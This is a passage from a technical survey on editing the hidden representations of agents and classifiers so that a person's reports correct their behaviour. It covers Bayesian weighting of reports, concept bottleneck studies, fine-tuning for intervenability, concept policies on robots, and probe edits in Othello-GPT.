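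Engineers can then run both embeddings through the remaining layers and compare the actions. Here the true embedding gives "stop" and the edited one gives "go", but the probe's reading doesn't show this error. With a recurrent policy, the two runs need the same history up to the edit; otherwise, the embeddings will also differ for other reasons.

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) used a reference of this kind for a recurrent network with 192 activations that predicts how two colliding objects will move. They wanted to change one object's velocity by editing the hidden state. They first gave the network an altered observation in the normal way and checked that it predicted the right motion. Then they added the entire resulting change in the hidden state directly to the original state, to check that the editing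 procedure worked. They tested smaller edits only after both checks.

Those edits used only four directions in the hidden state, derived from 1,024 pairs of states with and without a change in velocity. A formula set the size of the edit in each direction from the current situation and the requested change, so the edit didn't need the true hidden state at test time. After one edit, the network predicted the next 12 steps without further help. Two of three newly trained networks met the accuracy requirements both in scenes without collisions and in selected scenes with collisions. The third failed in the scenes without collisions.

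The controls in this study would also suit agents. Random edits of the same length failed in all three networks, and edits aimed at the wrong object or made at the wrong time did not pass for correct ones either. Edits to an object's position failed the tests for specificity, so Liu and Chen do not claim that those edits worked. In the driving example, engineers could compare an edit for a car ahead with a random edit of the same length and with an edit for a car behind.

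The 2022 agent simulations would have allowed such a comparison. Engineers without a simulator could take footage of drives in which the camera recorded another car, remove the car from the images and try to restore it by editing the agent's embedding. The removal has to resemble a real sensor failure, or the test will start from an embedding that the agent would never have while driving.

Even a good edit can't match z_true exactly, because the true observation usually contains details missing from the person's report. "Car nearby" doesn't specify the car's position, speed or size. It is fairer to compare z' with the average of the true embeddings from many scenes that fit the report, and to measure how much those embeddings vary. If z' is no further from the average than they usually are, the remaining difference may reflect only details the person didn't supply.

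## How should an edit use a person's report, and when is another correction better?

People can often tell an agent something useful without knowing what it should do next. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* argues for guiding an agent without dictating everything it does. In its example of a blindfolded parent, a person can report an obstacle without knowing where the child is.

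The argument assumes that the person and the agent each know something the other doesn't. If the person also knew the child's location, they could pick the move themselves. It also assumes that the policy learned to go around obstacles, that the edit leaves the parent's information about the goal intact, and that the person can judge the fact more reliably than the action. Laguna and colleagues make that last assumption about doctors. A specialist could replace a network's diagnosis, but the relationship between the findings and the diagnosis may be non-linear and unknown to the specialist.

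These assumptions often fail. A passenger who sees a child run into the road knows that the car should brake. Reporting "child ahead" would only add steps that could go wrong.

### Combining a report with the agent's evidence

The 2022 stopping threshold requires the probe to give the reported value a probability of about 99.9%, whatever the embedding contained before. This treats the person as almost infallible and discards the agent's own evidence. If either the person or the agent can be wrong, Bayes' rule gives a better target probability.

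Suppose the probe is calibrated, so that a car really is nearby in 5% of the cases to which it gives a 5% probability. Suppose also that the report r and the embedding z are independent given the property. In other words, once we know whether a car is there, the embedding doesn't help us predict what the person will report. The log-odds then add:

ln [P(car | z, r) / P(no car | z, r)] = ℓ + ln [P(r | car) / P(r | no car)]

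Here ℓ is the probe's logit. In the earlier example it is −3, a probability of about 5%. If the person reports a car 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't, a report of a car adds ln(0.90/0.05) = ln 18, or about 2.89, to the logit. The target logit is therefore −0.11, a probability of 47%.

That may seem low for such a reliable person. But in 1,000 situations where the probe's logit is −3, about 47 contain a car and 953 don't. The person correctly reports about 43 of the cars and also reports about 48 cars that aren't there, so slightly more than half of the reports are false. The table gives the targets for other reports:

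| Report | Added to the logit | Target logit | Probability of a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| "Car" | 2.89 | −0.11 | 47% |
| "No car" | −2.25 | −5.25 | 0.5% |
| "Car", from two people who judge independently | 5.78 | 2.78 | 94% |

The ratio would have to be about 20,000 instead of 18 to justify a target of 99.9%. A person who notices 90% of cars could raise at most one false alarm per 22,000 situations without a car. The formula is the two-class case of the method Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers used to combine people's labels with a classifier's probabilities.

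A smaller edit can still change the action. In the example where the policy's score is v·z with v = (−1, −1), raising the logit by 2.89 lowers the score from 1 to −0.73, and the agent stops. If a collision is ten times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is better whenever the probability of a car is above 1/11, or 9%, so stopping at 47% is sensible.

A policy that trained with good sensors may not treat a logit near zero as an even chance, because it rarely encountered embeddings that left the presence of a car in doubt. An engineer could instead make two copies of the embedding, edit one fully to "car" and the other fully to "no car", and run the policy on both. The engineer could then choose between the two actions using the 47% probability and how bad each mistake would be.

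### When the log-odds don't add

Adding log-odds works badly if the probe's confidence is wrong. With weights ten times as large, as in the earlier example, the logit is −30 instead of −3, and a report that adds 2.89 barely changes the probability. The logits also need correcting if the property's frequency differs between training and use. If half of the probe's training examples contained a car but only a tenth of real situations do, the engineer should subtract ln 9, or about 2.2, from every logit. A logit of −3 then becomes −5.2, and the same report raises the probability to only 9%.

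The most important exception is a blind agent, whose camera can't detect cars at all. Its embedding is the same whether or not a car is there, so the probe's reading of −3 is no evidence, and the calculation should start from how common cars are. If a car is nearby 20% of the time, the log-odds before the report are −1.39, and the report raises them to 1.5, a probability of 82%. If the person gives a false alarm only 0.1% of the time, the probability is 99.6%.

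Overriding the probe's reading completely is right when engineers know that the agent cannot see the facts and that the person reports them reliably. Both conditions held in the 2022 agent simulations, where a program hid or falsified the facts and then reported the true ones. On the road, it is hard to know that the camera has failed, because a missed car and an empty road can produce the same embedding.

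The person's errors may also not be independent of the agent's. Fog may hide a car from both the person and the camera, and someone who watches the agent's own video feed will tend to share its mistakes. In either case, the person's agreement with the agent is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Repeated reports cause a similar problem. If one person reports the same car at three successive timesteps, adding 2.89 each time gives a logit of 5.67 and a probability of 99.7%. But they may have mistaken a shadow for a car once and repeated the mistake twice. In a policy with memory, an earlier edit may also still affect the embedding, so the new logit may already include the first report.

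### Uncertain and partial reports

Most research on people's corrections uses concept bottleneck models, which predict named properties (concepts) and calculate their output from those predictions. The user can overwrite a predicted property without a probe or an edit to an embedding. These studies are therefore better evidence about how people report facts than about how a policy responds to an edit.

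*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, found that such corrections made bird classification much more accurate. The researchers called the results optimistic because they had assumed that experts never misidentify a property. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), by Collins, Raman and colleagues, dropped that assumption and allowed corrections to be probabilities. Models trained only on definite values gained much less from uncertain corrections than from definite ones, even when the simulated uncertainty was low.

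The team also used real judgments from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Its annotators marked each judgment as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but nobody recorded what probability they meant by "probably". Changing the number assigned to that word sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. The corrections were also much less useful when the team spread an annotator's doubt over every beak shape instead of only the ones the annotator was considering. Somebody who hesitates between a dagger-like and a pointed beak may be certain that it isn't rounded.

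To get more detailed reports, Collins and colleagues asked 89 people to assess 28 groups of properties, such as wing color, in two photographs each. The participants gave a probability for every option they thought plausible. Most were reasonably well calibrated, although their scores improved because they could easily give 0% to many rare colors. On average, their small probabilities were too low and their large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0% and 100%.

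These extremes would be a problem for the log-odds formula. If we treat a stated 100% as the true probability, its log-odds are infinite, so no evidence from the agent can outweigh it. It would be safer to record how often a person's "certain" reports turn out to be right and use that frequency.

A system shouldn't record a property as absent just because people can't see it. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the common practice of setting hidden properties to zero. They used only bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every property correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rate rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern whose wings are out of view still has black wings, but setting that property to zero records that it doesn't.

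If a truck blocks a driver's view, the driver is equally likely to say "I can't see" whether or not there is a car behind it, so this report should add nothing to the logit. Silence should usually add nothing either, unless we know that the person was watching and would have spoken up.

### Which facts to ask for

A person has time to check only a few properties, so the order matters. Shin and colleagues compared several orders on the bird photographs, using correct values from the dataset in place of human answers. To halve the error rate, they had to correct 43 properties when they chose at random, but only 12 when they started with those for which the model's predictions were least certain.

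Choosing questions by uncertainty alone can waste them, because the answer may not affect the output. Another of their rules estimates how much the final prediction would change if the property were present and if it were absent, then weights each change by the model's probability for that case. This rule worked best on photographs of skin disease, though its lead over random order was smaller there. It also requires more computation, running the final part of the network 226 times for the 112 properties in the bird model. For an embedding edit, each hypothetical value would need its own edit.

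Neither rule would help much with a blind car. At a logit of −3, the probe gives "no car" a probability of 95%, so the first rule would rank "is there a car nearby?" far down its list of uncertain properties. The second rule would give a car's effect only 5% of the weight. A system that chooses its questions from its own readings can miss the failures where a person's help is most valuable, so people also need a way to volunteer facts.

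A person's answers may be worse than the model's. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to decide, for each property, whether to predict it or ask a person. The objective counts 1 for each wrong answer, whoever gives it, and adds a cost λ for each question. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

P(model is wrong) > P(person is wrong) + λ

If the penalty for asking is λ = 0.05 and the person is right 80% of the time, the model should ask only when its own chance of error is above 25%. In a test on synthetic data, the system left every final prediction to the simulated expert when λ was below 0.05. This method uses either the model's answer or the person's, whereas adding log-odds uses both. But this method doesn't need to assume that the person's and the model's mistakes are independent, because it learns from examples where those mistakes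 may be related.

### What happens when real people make the corrections

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people could use sliders to adjust the properties a model predicted. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on 70% of the images. Seven participants made 93 adjustments between them and diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the others, which is no meaningful difference in such a small group.

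In the second study, 104 participants played blackjack with advice from a model. This resembles the case of the blindfolded parent, since a player can read the cards without knowing the best move. The model's properties described the cards, and its output was the move recommended by a strategy guide. Half of the participants used a version trained with differently styled aces and sevens, so it sometimes misread the standard ones.

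Of the 52 players who could adjust properties, only 23 did. Adjustments seemed to help players with the less accurate model, but across both models the 23 didn't do significantly better than the other 29. The 23 did agree with the model more often, and Furby and colleagues concluded that adjustments can lead to too much trust.

The result was weak partly because people often used the sliders to explore. The researchers classified 160 of the 243 adjustments in the blackjack study as experiments or uncertain changes rather than clear corrections, and in 60 cases the player ended up close to the original value. An agent that acted on every adjustment would treat experiments as reports, so an interface for embedding edits would need to distinguish the two.

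Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran much larger studies, with 705 participants after exclusions. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone, see the model's answer, see its answer and six predicted properties, or also change those properties:

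| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with its answer and properties | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy when participants could also change properties | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong properties that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct properties that participants changed | 9% | 5% |

Being able to change properties added almost no benefit over just seeing them. In both studies, about a third of the people with this option never used it. Without those people, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the model's answer alone, but people who choose to make corrections may be more careful in general. Leaving out the same group made no difference for the emails, where properties such as "time pressure" are harder to judge than the color of a bird's chest.

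The last two rows, which matter most for editing, imply that a change was 6.6 times as likely when the model's reading of a sparrow was wrong as when it was right, but only 2.4 times as likely for an email. If one in ten of the model's readings were wrong, 42% of the changes to sparrow properties and 21% of the changes to email properties would be corrections, and the rest would introduce new errors. Some participants may have been experimenting, so these figures could understate how reliable deliberate reports are. Even so, they make it hard to justify pushing a probe to 99.9% after every change.

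### Overriding, correcting the input, editing or retraining

An edit is one of several ways to correct an agent, and each asks for something different:

| Correction | What people must provide | What the network must allow | Time and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override the action | the right action | control of its output | immediate, but only for as long as the person stays in control |
| Correct the input | the fact, in full input format | access to its input | one normal run, repeated while the sensor is failing |
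| Edit the embedding | a value for a property that has a probe | access to a hidden layer, and later layers that use the property | a formula or a search, usually repeated while the sensor is failing |
| Retrain | examples of the failure and a training signal | changes to its weights | too slow for the current situation, but lasting |

Correcting the input is simpler whenever a person can write the fact in the agent's input format. The policy at the simulated intersection receives the occupancy of the eight surrounding cells. Somebody who knows which cell the other car is in can mark that cell as occupied, and the policy's early layers will compute the embedding from the corrected input. This requires no probe or choice of layer, and it can't leave a copy of the property that the policy uses uncorrected. A correct input also produces the kind of embedding the later layers were trained on.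 The same applies to the lost child example, where the input is a location.

Camera images are harder to edit. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted property from altering the raw input so that the model detects the property, for example by digitally enhancing the dots in a photograph of skin. For a driving agent, altering the input would mean painting in a car with a plausible position, size and lighting, and keeping it consistent from frame to frame. A person who has only seen headlights behind a hedge doesn't know these details. An embedding edit needs only "car nearby", but the probe's gradient then fills in the missing details in a way nobody has checked.

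Adding a fact is easy when the representation is text. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes classifiers that turn an image into a caption and then classify the caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the 20 classes each classifier got wrong most often. But the researchers added the top-ranked concept from the true class, so it was close to a hint about the answer.

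Text can also express doubt. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave three language models written descriptions of birds and asked them to choose among seven to nine species. They then added the annotators' "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" to each detail. This raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points on macro-F1, a score that balances missed and false identifications and counts every species equally. For models that could also see the photograph, the gain was at most about 2 points. None of the models needed training or a formula to use the information, but the test doesn't show whether the models gave each word the right weight.

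Overriding the agent's action suits emergencies, when putting a fact into words can take too long. A car at 50 kilometers per hour travels about 14 meters every second. Overriding is also the only immediate remedy when the policy responds badly to true information. However, the person must know what to do and keep doing it until the agent can safely take over again.

Retraining makes sense when the same failure keeps returning or the policy doesn't use the property at all. Confirmed reports can also help with retraining, because each one labels a situation in which the agent lacked a fact. After retraining, the engineers need new probes.

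## Can a policy be trained to respond better to edits?

If a policy doesn't use a property, editing that property has no effect, so engineers have to train the policy further or train a new one. They can fine-tune a finished network, continuing its training with a new objective so that its later layers respond to edits. Or they can build a concept policy, which predicts named properties and chooses its action from them. Either way, they give up the main convenience of the 2022 proposal, which was that it left the policy unchanged.

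### Measuring how much edits help

Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the expected prediction loss before an edit minus the loss after it:

intervenability = E[L(M_k+(z), y) − L(M_k+(z'), y)]

Here y is the correct output, L is the network's usual prediction loss, and z' comes from the search that balances agreement with the person against staying close to z. The average is over examples and the values that people might report. If it is positive, edits help on average.

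In the driving example, the edit moves the embedding from (1, −2) to (2.2, 0.4). Suppose a car really is nearby, so "stop" is right, and the policy's probability of "go" is the sigmoid of the action score. The loss is then log(1 + e^score). For the policy with v = (−1, −1), the edit lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.07, a difference of 1.24. For the policy with v = (2, −1), the score stays at 4, so the difference is zero.

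A network can have low intervenability for good reasons. Laguna and colleagues point out that a network should ignore properties that have nothing to do with its output, and that a correct report adds little if the network already represents the property almost perfectly. Engineers would therefore have to measure an agent's intervenability in situations where a sensor has failed. A network can also have high intervenability because it does badly without edits and so has more to gain from them.

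### Fine-tuning the later layers

Training could raise intervenability simply by making the unedited network worse. Laguna and colleagues therefore combine it with the ordinary prediction loss. If L₀ is the loss without an edit and L₁ the loss after one, they minimize the average of

L₀ − β(L₀ − L₁) = (1 − β)L₀ + βL₁

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on intervenability.

In the general version, training changes the whole network, so engineers would also have to keep retraining the probe and search for z' at every step.

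With β = 1, the unedited loss drops out, leaving only L₁. The early layers still affect L₁ through z, but the later layers can learn a better response to z' without them changing, so the researchers freeze the early layers. The embeddings then stay the same, so the probe stays valid and can be frozen too. Each training step sets a random half of the properties to their true values, searches for z', runs the later layers on it and adjusts only those layers' weights.

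The policy with v = (2, −1) shows what this does. To lower the score at the edited embedding, a training step subtracts a multiple of z' from v. If the multiple is 1, the new v is (−0.2, −1.4):

| | v·w | Score without edit | Score after edit | Action | Intervenability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training step | 0 | 4 | 4 | go, then go | 0 |
| After the training step | −3 | 2.6 | −1 | go, then stop | 2.36 |

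The fine-tuning step turned the direction that drives the action so that it overlaps with the direction the probe reads. It also lowered the unedited score from 4 to 2.6, so fine-tuning can change what an agent does when nobody reports anything. The fine-tuned policy's intervenability is higher than the 1.24 of the policy that responded well from the start, but only because the fine-tuned policy has a higher unedited loss (2.67 instead of 1.31).

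### Results on classifiers

Laguna and colleagues tested fine-tuning in 2024 on classifiers, not agents. They compared it with the unmodified network and with a concept bottleneck model.

The synthetic data had 30 yes-or-no properties that fully determined the answer. The animal photographs, from the Animals with Attributes 2 collection, covered 50 species and 85 attributes. The chest X-rays came with 13 labels, such as "fracture" or "pneumonia", and the network had to decide whether there was any finding.

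The numbers below are areas under the ROC curve without edits. For a yes-or-no output, this area is the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The paper presents the results after edits as curves, so the last column describes them in words.

| Data | Unmodified | Concept bottleneck | Fine-tuned | Effect of correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.695 | helped the unmodified network least; fine-tuned about level with the bottleneck |
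| Animals | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.996 | helped the unmodified network; fine-tuned ahead of the bottleneck |
| Chest X-rays | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.808 | did not help the unmodified network; fine-tuned ahead of the bottleneck |

The X-ray results are the strongest argument for fine-tuning. Because a fracture counts as a finding, correctly reporting one should determine the answer, yet edits didn't improve the unmodified network's predictions. Its linear probes were mediocre, with an average score of 0.743, but edits helped in the synthetic experiment even though the probes there scored only 0.716. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the X-ray network may not rely strongly on the properties being edited, which is the problem fine-tuning addresses.

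Fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly on these three datasets and made the predicted probabilities more reliable. On the X-rays, the Brier score, a measure of squared error in the probabilities, fell from 0.444 to 0.314. But on bird photographs, the fine-tuned network was visibly worse without edits than the unmodified one. The researchers attribute this to a poor association between the bird properties and the network's embeddings.

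In another synthetic test, the researchers supplied labels for only 30 of the 120 properties that determined the answer. The concept bottleneck model did worse than the unmodified network because its output could depend only on those 30. The fine-tuned network also did better than the concept bottleneck model, and edits to it were more effective than edits to the unmodified network. A more obvious approach is to feed the reported values into the later layers as extra inputs and train those layers to use them. Correct reports improved results less with this approach than with edits to the unmodified network.

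The method also needs few labels. On the synthetic data, edits to the fine-tuned network still had a clear effect when the researchers used only 0.5% of the labeled validation set, or about 50 examples.

All these results come from linear probes. In unmodified networks, probes with one hidden layer made edits more effective on the synthetic data and the animals. A better probe might therefore give some of the benefit of fine-tuning without changing the network, but the paper doesn't compare a fine-tuned network with an unmodified one edited using a non-linear probe.

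To fine-tune an agent, engineers would also need to know the correct action for each edit. In a simulator, they could run the policy with the other car visible and record its action, then hide the car, edit the embedding and train the later layers to produce the same action. They would then have to retest the agent without any reports, since a changed action changes the situations the agent meets next.

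### Building properties into the policy

Engineers who are training a new policy can make the properties part of it. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split the network at a concept layer:

x = π₁(o)

action = π₂(c(x), r(x))

The early layers, π₁, turn the observation o into x. The concept layer, c, predicts the value of each named property. A residual path, r, carries everything else the later layers, π₂, might need. Training rewards good play as usual and also penalizes wrong property predictions. The researchers call a policy "soft" if it has a residual path and "hard" if it doesn't.

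A person's value overwrites the prediction in c(x), as in a concept bottleneck model, so the later layers receive exactly the reported value.

However, the residual path could hold another copy of the property, which the correction would miss. To discourage this, the researchers whiten the concept and residual activations together, using

X' = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ(X − μ)

where X holds the activations, μ their averages, and D and Λ the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Full whitening leaves every pair of activations uncorrelated. In practice, the researchers used an approximate method and stopped it after two iterations, because more made training less efficient, so some correlation can remain.

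Even full whitening removes only linear relationships. If "car nearby" is true when one residual activation is high and another is low, as in the earlier example, later layers can compute the property from both activations even if neither correlates with it.

### A game of robot tag

Zabounidis and colleagues tested concept policies in a game where one team tries to reach a goal and the other defends it by tagging the attackers. The attackers followed scripted strategies, and only the defenders learned. The hard policy predicted five kinds of property for its opponents:

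- whether one was in tagging range
- which strategy they were following
- which one to pursue
- the angle to each
- the distance to each

The soft policy predicted only the first three and had a residual path for the rest.

After training in simulation, the defenders also played on real wheeled robots, two against two, without further training. The table gives the share of games they won, first without corrections and then with a program correcting every wrong property at every timestep:

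| Setting | Hard policy | Soft policy | No concept layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 83%, 84% | 51%, 55% | 19% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 74%, 80% | 55%, 57% | 16% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 78%, 86% | 32%, 40% | 31% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25%, 95% | 10%, 0% | 35% |

Corrections raised the hard policy's wins on real robots from 5 to 19 out of 20 games, the only statistically significant gain from corrections in the study. The soft policy fell from two wins to none, which could be chance. The policy without a concept layer did no worse on real robots than in simulation because it had learned to ignore its opponents and drive in circles, tagging constantly.

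The hard policy's uncorrected record fell because its estimates of the real robots' properties were poor. The mean squared error of its angle estimates rose from 0.10 to 3.48, and its estimate of the attackers' strategy was wrong 53% of the time. But the robots' observations came from a motion-capture system and already included everyone's position and orientation. For angles and distances, the corrections therefore bypassed early layers that had processed good data incorrectly, rather than supplying missing information. A blinded car does lack information, although overwriting a property could help there too.

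Correcting angles and distances mattered most. The real robots won 80% of games when only those two were corrected and 20% when only the other three properties were, no better than with no corrections. They won 60% when everything except the strategy was corrected, but the difference between 12 and 16 wins in 20 games could be chance.

Forced values also had the effects their names suggest. When the researchers set the range property to "in range", the defenders tried to tag far more often. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) used forced values to test for coordination. If forcing one agent's properties to wrong values for its teammates makes the team do worse, that agent was coordinating with them.

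### Why the residual path resists correction

A correction changes π₂(c(x), r(x)) to π₂(c', r(x)), so any error in r(x) stays. Suppose a driving policy's score is 1 − c − r, where c is 1 for "car nearby" and 0 otherwise, and r is normally 1 when the road ahead is blocked and −1 when it is clear. If a failed camera gives c = 0 and r = −1, the score is 2 and the car goes. Overwriting c with 1 lowers the score only to 1, so the car still goes. A person can't overwrite r too, because the residual activations have no names and the person doesn't know what values they should have.

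This probably happened to the soft policy on the real robots. Its three properties didn't include angles or distances, so the residual path had to carry them, and it carried the early layers' errors too. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the residual path, because the hard policy also won only 20% of games when the program corrected just those three properties. A soft policy with all five properties would be a better test.

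Leaving out the residual path isn't a general solution. In simulation, a hard policy trained without angles and distances won 23% of games, while the soft policy with the same three properties won 51%. Engineers could instead train a probe on r(x) and edit the residual activations as they would any other embedding, but they would be just as uncertain whether the edit would affect the action.

*V-CEM* (2025) found a related problem in classifiers that represent each property with a vector instead of one number, which leaves room for other information. These models are more accurate than plain concept bottlenecks, but respond poorly to corrections on data unlike their training data. The paper's variational version restores much of their response to corrections while keeping the accuracy on data like the training data.

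*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes a model for encoding information in its predicted properties beyond the properties themselves. With this penalty, accuracy rose steadily with each group of properties the researchers corrected. Models restricted to yes-or-no values also became accurate after many corrections, but they started with much lower accuracy and gained little from the first few corrections.

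### Choosing which properties to build in

The list of properties limits how good a concept policy can be, and engineers have usually written that list by hand. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) choose the list automatically from a larger set of candidates. Their rule keeps properties that separate situations in which the agent's choices have different consequences.

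They measure consequences with Q(s, a), the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting less. The distance between two situations is

D(s, s') = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s', a)|

If the chosen properties have the same values in two situations, a policy that depends only on those properties must act the same way in both. The rule picks a fixed number of properties to minimize the total distance over the pairs they fail to separate. Another goal is to separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the best actions differ.

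In the paper's example, an agent moves around a ring of four positions and receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at position 1 or 3. If the policy has access only to whether its position is even, it can stay on odd positions and leave even ones, for an average total reward of 9.5. If it has access only to whether its position is divisible by three, it must treat positions 1, 2 and 4 alike. It then has to leave position 1, although staying would earn more reward, and its average total falls to 9.1.

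These totals imply that each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. Staying is worth 10 at position 1 and 8.1 at position 2, so D = 1.9. The "even" property separates these two positions. It merges only 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and D = 0 for both pairs.

Raman and colleagues also prove that using only the chosen properties loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in reward, where ε is the largest distance the properties fail to separate and γ is the discount on later rewards. For the divisible-by-three property, this limit is 380, but no policy can earn more than 10, so the experiments are much better evidence for the rule than the theorem is.

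The experiments tested corrections in four games. To leave enough errors to correct, the researchers cut short the training in all of them except CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A program then corrected a random half of the chosen properties. The researchers compared the resulting reward with that of three alternatives, which chose properties at random, by how evenly their values varied, or by how well they explained differences in Q:

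| Game | Advantage over the alternatives after correction |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 40% |
| MiniGrid (find a key and open a door) | 87% |
| Pong | 4% |
| Boxing | 0.5% |

The rule's advantage was large where the alternatives could leave out an essential property. In MiniGrid, the rule consistently selected properties for the direction the agent faces, which the two non-random alternatives left out. Without the direction, an agent can't tell where a step forward will take it. In CartPole, the main experiments kept only three of the 12 candidates, so one poor choice could do a lot of harm.

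The paper doesn't explain the small gains in Pong and Boxing, but overlap between candidates is a likely reason. Pong has 228 candidates, a quarter of which is 57, and many are different thresholds for the same positions and speeds. If one is missing, another often provides almost the same information. Boxing's candidates overlap similarly.

These percentages compare rewards after correction, not the improvement that corrections caused. In CartPole, the rule was already at least 58% ahead of the best alternative without corrections. Correcting half of its properties raised its reward by only 7%, and its lead shrank to 40%. If both experiments used the same settings, the best alternative gained about 20% from the same amount of correction. When the program corrected three-quarters of the properties, the rule's reward rose by 30% and its lead grew to 73%. CartPole results vary a lot between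 runs, so the evidence that well-chosen properties make corrections more effective is weaker than the evidence that well-chosen properties make better policies.

A variant of the rule favors properties that the network predicts reliably, but it sometimes did worse after corrections. Engineers who expect people to correct a property should probably choose it for its effect on the decision, even if the network predicts it badly.

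### Explicit properties or a probe added later

With a hard concept policy, engineers know that a report reaches the layers that choose the action, because those layers receive only the properties. The report may not change the action, and often it shouldn't. *Prism* (2026) replaced the concept that a Go-playing agent had assigned to a position with other concepts, and the agent's move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials.

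To train a concept policy, engineers have to list the properties and label them. If they leave out "ice", a driver can't report ice to the policy, and a hard policy can't respond to ice at all unless another property reflects it. Labels are easy to get in a simulator, and the tag-playing robots learned better with them. But *Measuring What Matters* found that one type of concept classifier was more accurate in every run when training left out the concepts.

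*Escaping Local Views* (2026) avoids the labels by letting agents in a team combat game discover their own concepts. Fixing any one of three concepts at 0 or 1 cut the win rate from 100% to between 0% and 70% (ten games per setting), so the agents depended on them. But a person can't report the value of a discovered concept until someone has worked out what it stands for.

Engineers can also add a concept layer to a finished network. *Concept Layers* (2025) briefly demonstrates this on a customer-review classifier, where weakening the "Economy" concept changed some predictions from negative to positive. Laguna and colleagues tried replacing a network's later layers with new ones that receive only the probe's predictions. When the list of properties was incomplete, correct reports made that network's predictions worse.

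A probe requires much less work, because engineers can train one for a single property after they have finished the policy, even if they never planned for people to correct it. But the probe may read a copy of the property that the policy doesn't use, so they have to test for that in every policy. For a new driving policy, it would make sense to build in the facts that sensors are most likely to miss, such as a nearby car, and to keep a residual path for everything else. If drivers later report something that wasn't built in, the engineers can use a probe to look for it in the residual path before deciding whether to retrain.

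## Does the method work on robots, game players and language-model agents?

Since 2022, researchers have edited the hidden layers of a board-game model, flying robots and language-model agents, sometimes with large effects. Few of these experiments test the 2022 proposal directly. Some edits changed a goal or a habit instead of a fact about the world, and others came from a separately trained network instead of a probe. In every experiment, a program or the researchers set the target of the edit, so none shows how an agent would respond to reports from a person watching it.

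### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. The lists gave only the squares played, not the state of the board. The model still learned to predict legal moves, and non-linear probes could read the contents of each square from its hidden layers.

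The researchers then used gradient descent through a probe to change a disc's color in the embedding. They repeated the edit in successive layers, which probably matters because a transformer's later layers can still recover the original board from the list of moves. Some moves that are legal on the original board are illegal on the edited one, so the model's predictions show which board it is using. The predictions after the edit matched the edited board much better than the predictions without an edit did, even for boards that no legal game could produce. This experiment comes closest to the 2022 procedure because it used a probe to edit a belief about the world.

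Linear probes did poorly at first, when they had to predict whether a disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probes worked well with the labels "mine" (a disc of the player about to move) and "theirs". Adding or subtracting a vector was then enough to change the predicted moves.

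Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, but a linear probe can't. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m·t

Suppose the embedding stores m and t in separate activations. A linear probe can read m directly. But black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No flat boundary separates the two colors, so a linear probe for color can get at most three of the four combinations right. The pattern is the same as in the earlier example, where a car is nearby if one activation is high and the other low.

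The choice of labels also affects the edit. Changing a disc from "theirs" to "mine" uses the same vector on every turn, whereas changing it to black requires adding that vector on Black's turns and subtracting it on White's. A person could still report "black", and software could convert the report by looking up whose turn it is. Similarly, a driving policy may represent other cars relative to its own heading. If a person reports a car to the north, software would need to use that heading to convert the report to, for example, "on the left" before the edit.

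### Trying to change an agent's goal

Probes were much less useful in an attempt to change the goals of an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, crafts tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement. Its policy is a transformer with about five million weights.

Researchers listed goals that an agent might be pursuing, including intermediate steps towards later achievements, and trained linear probes to predict these goals from its activations. The probes were very accurate, but so were linear probes given only the agent's raw observation. Adding the first probes' weight vectors to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

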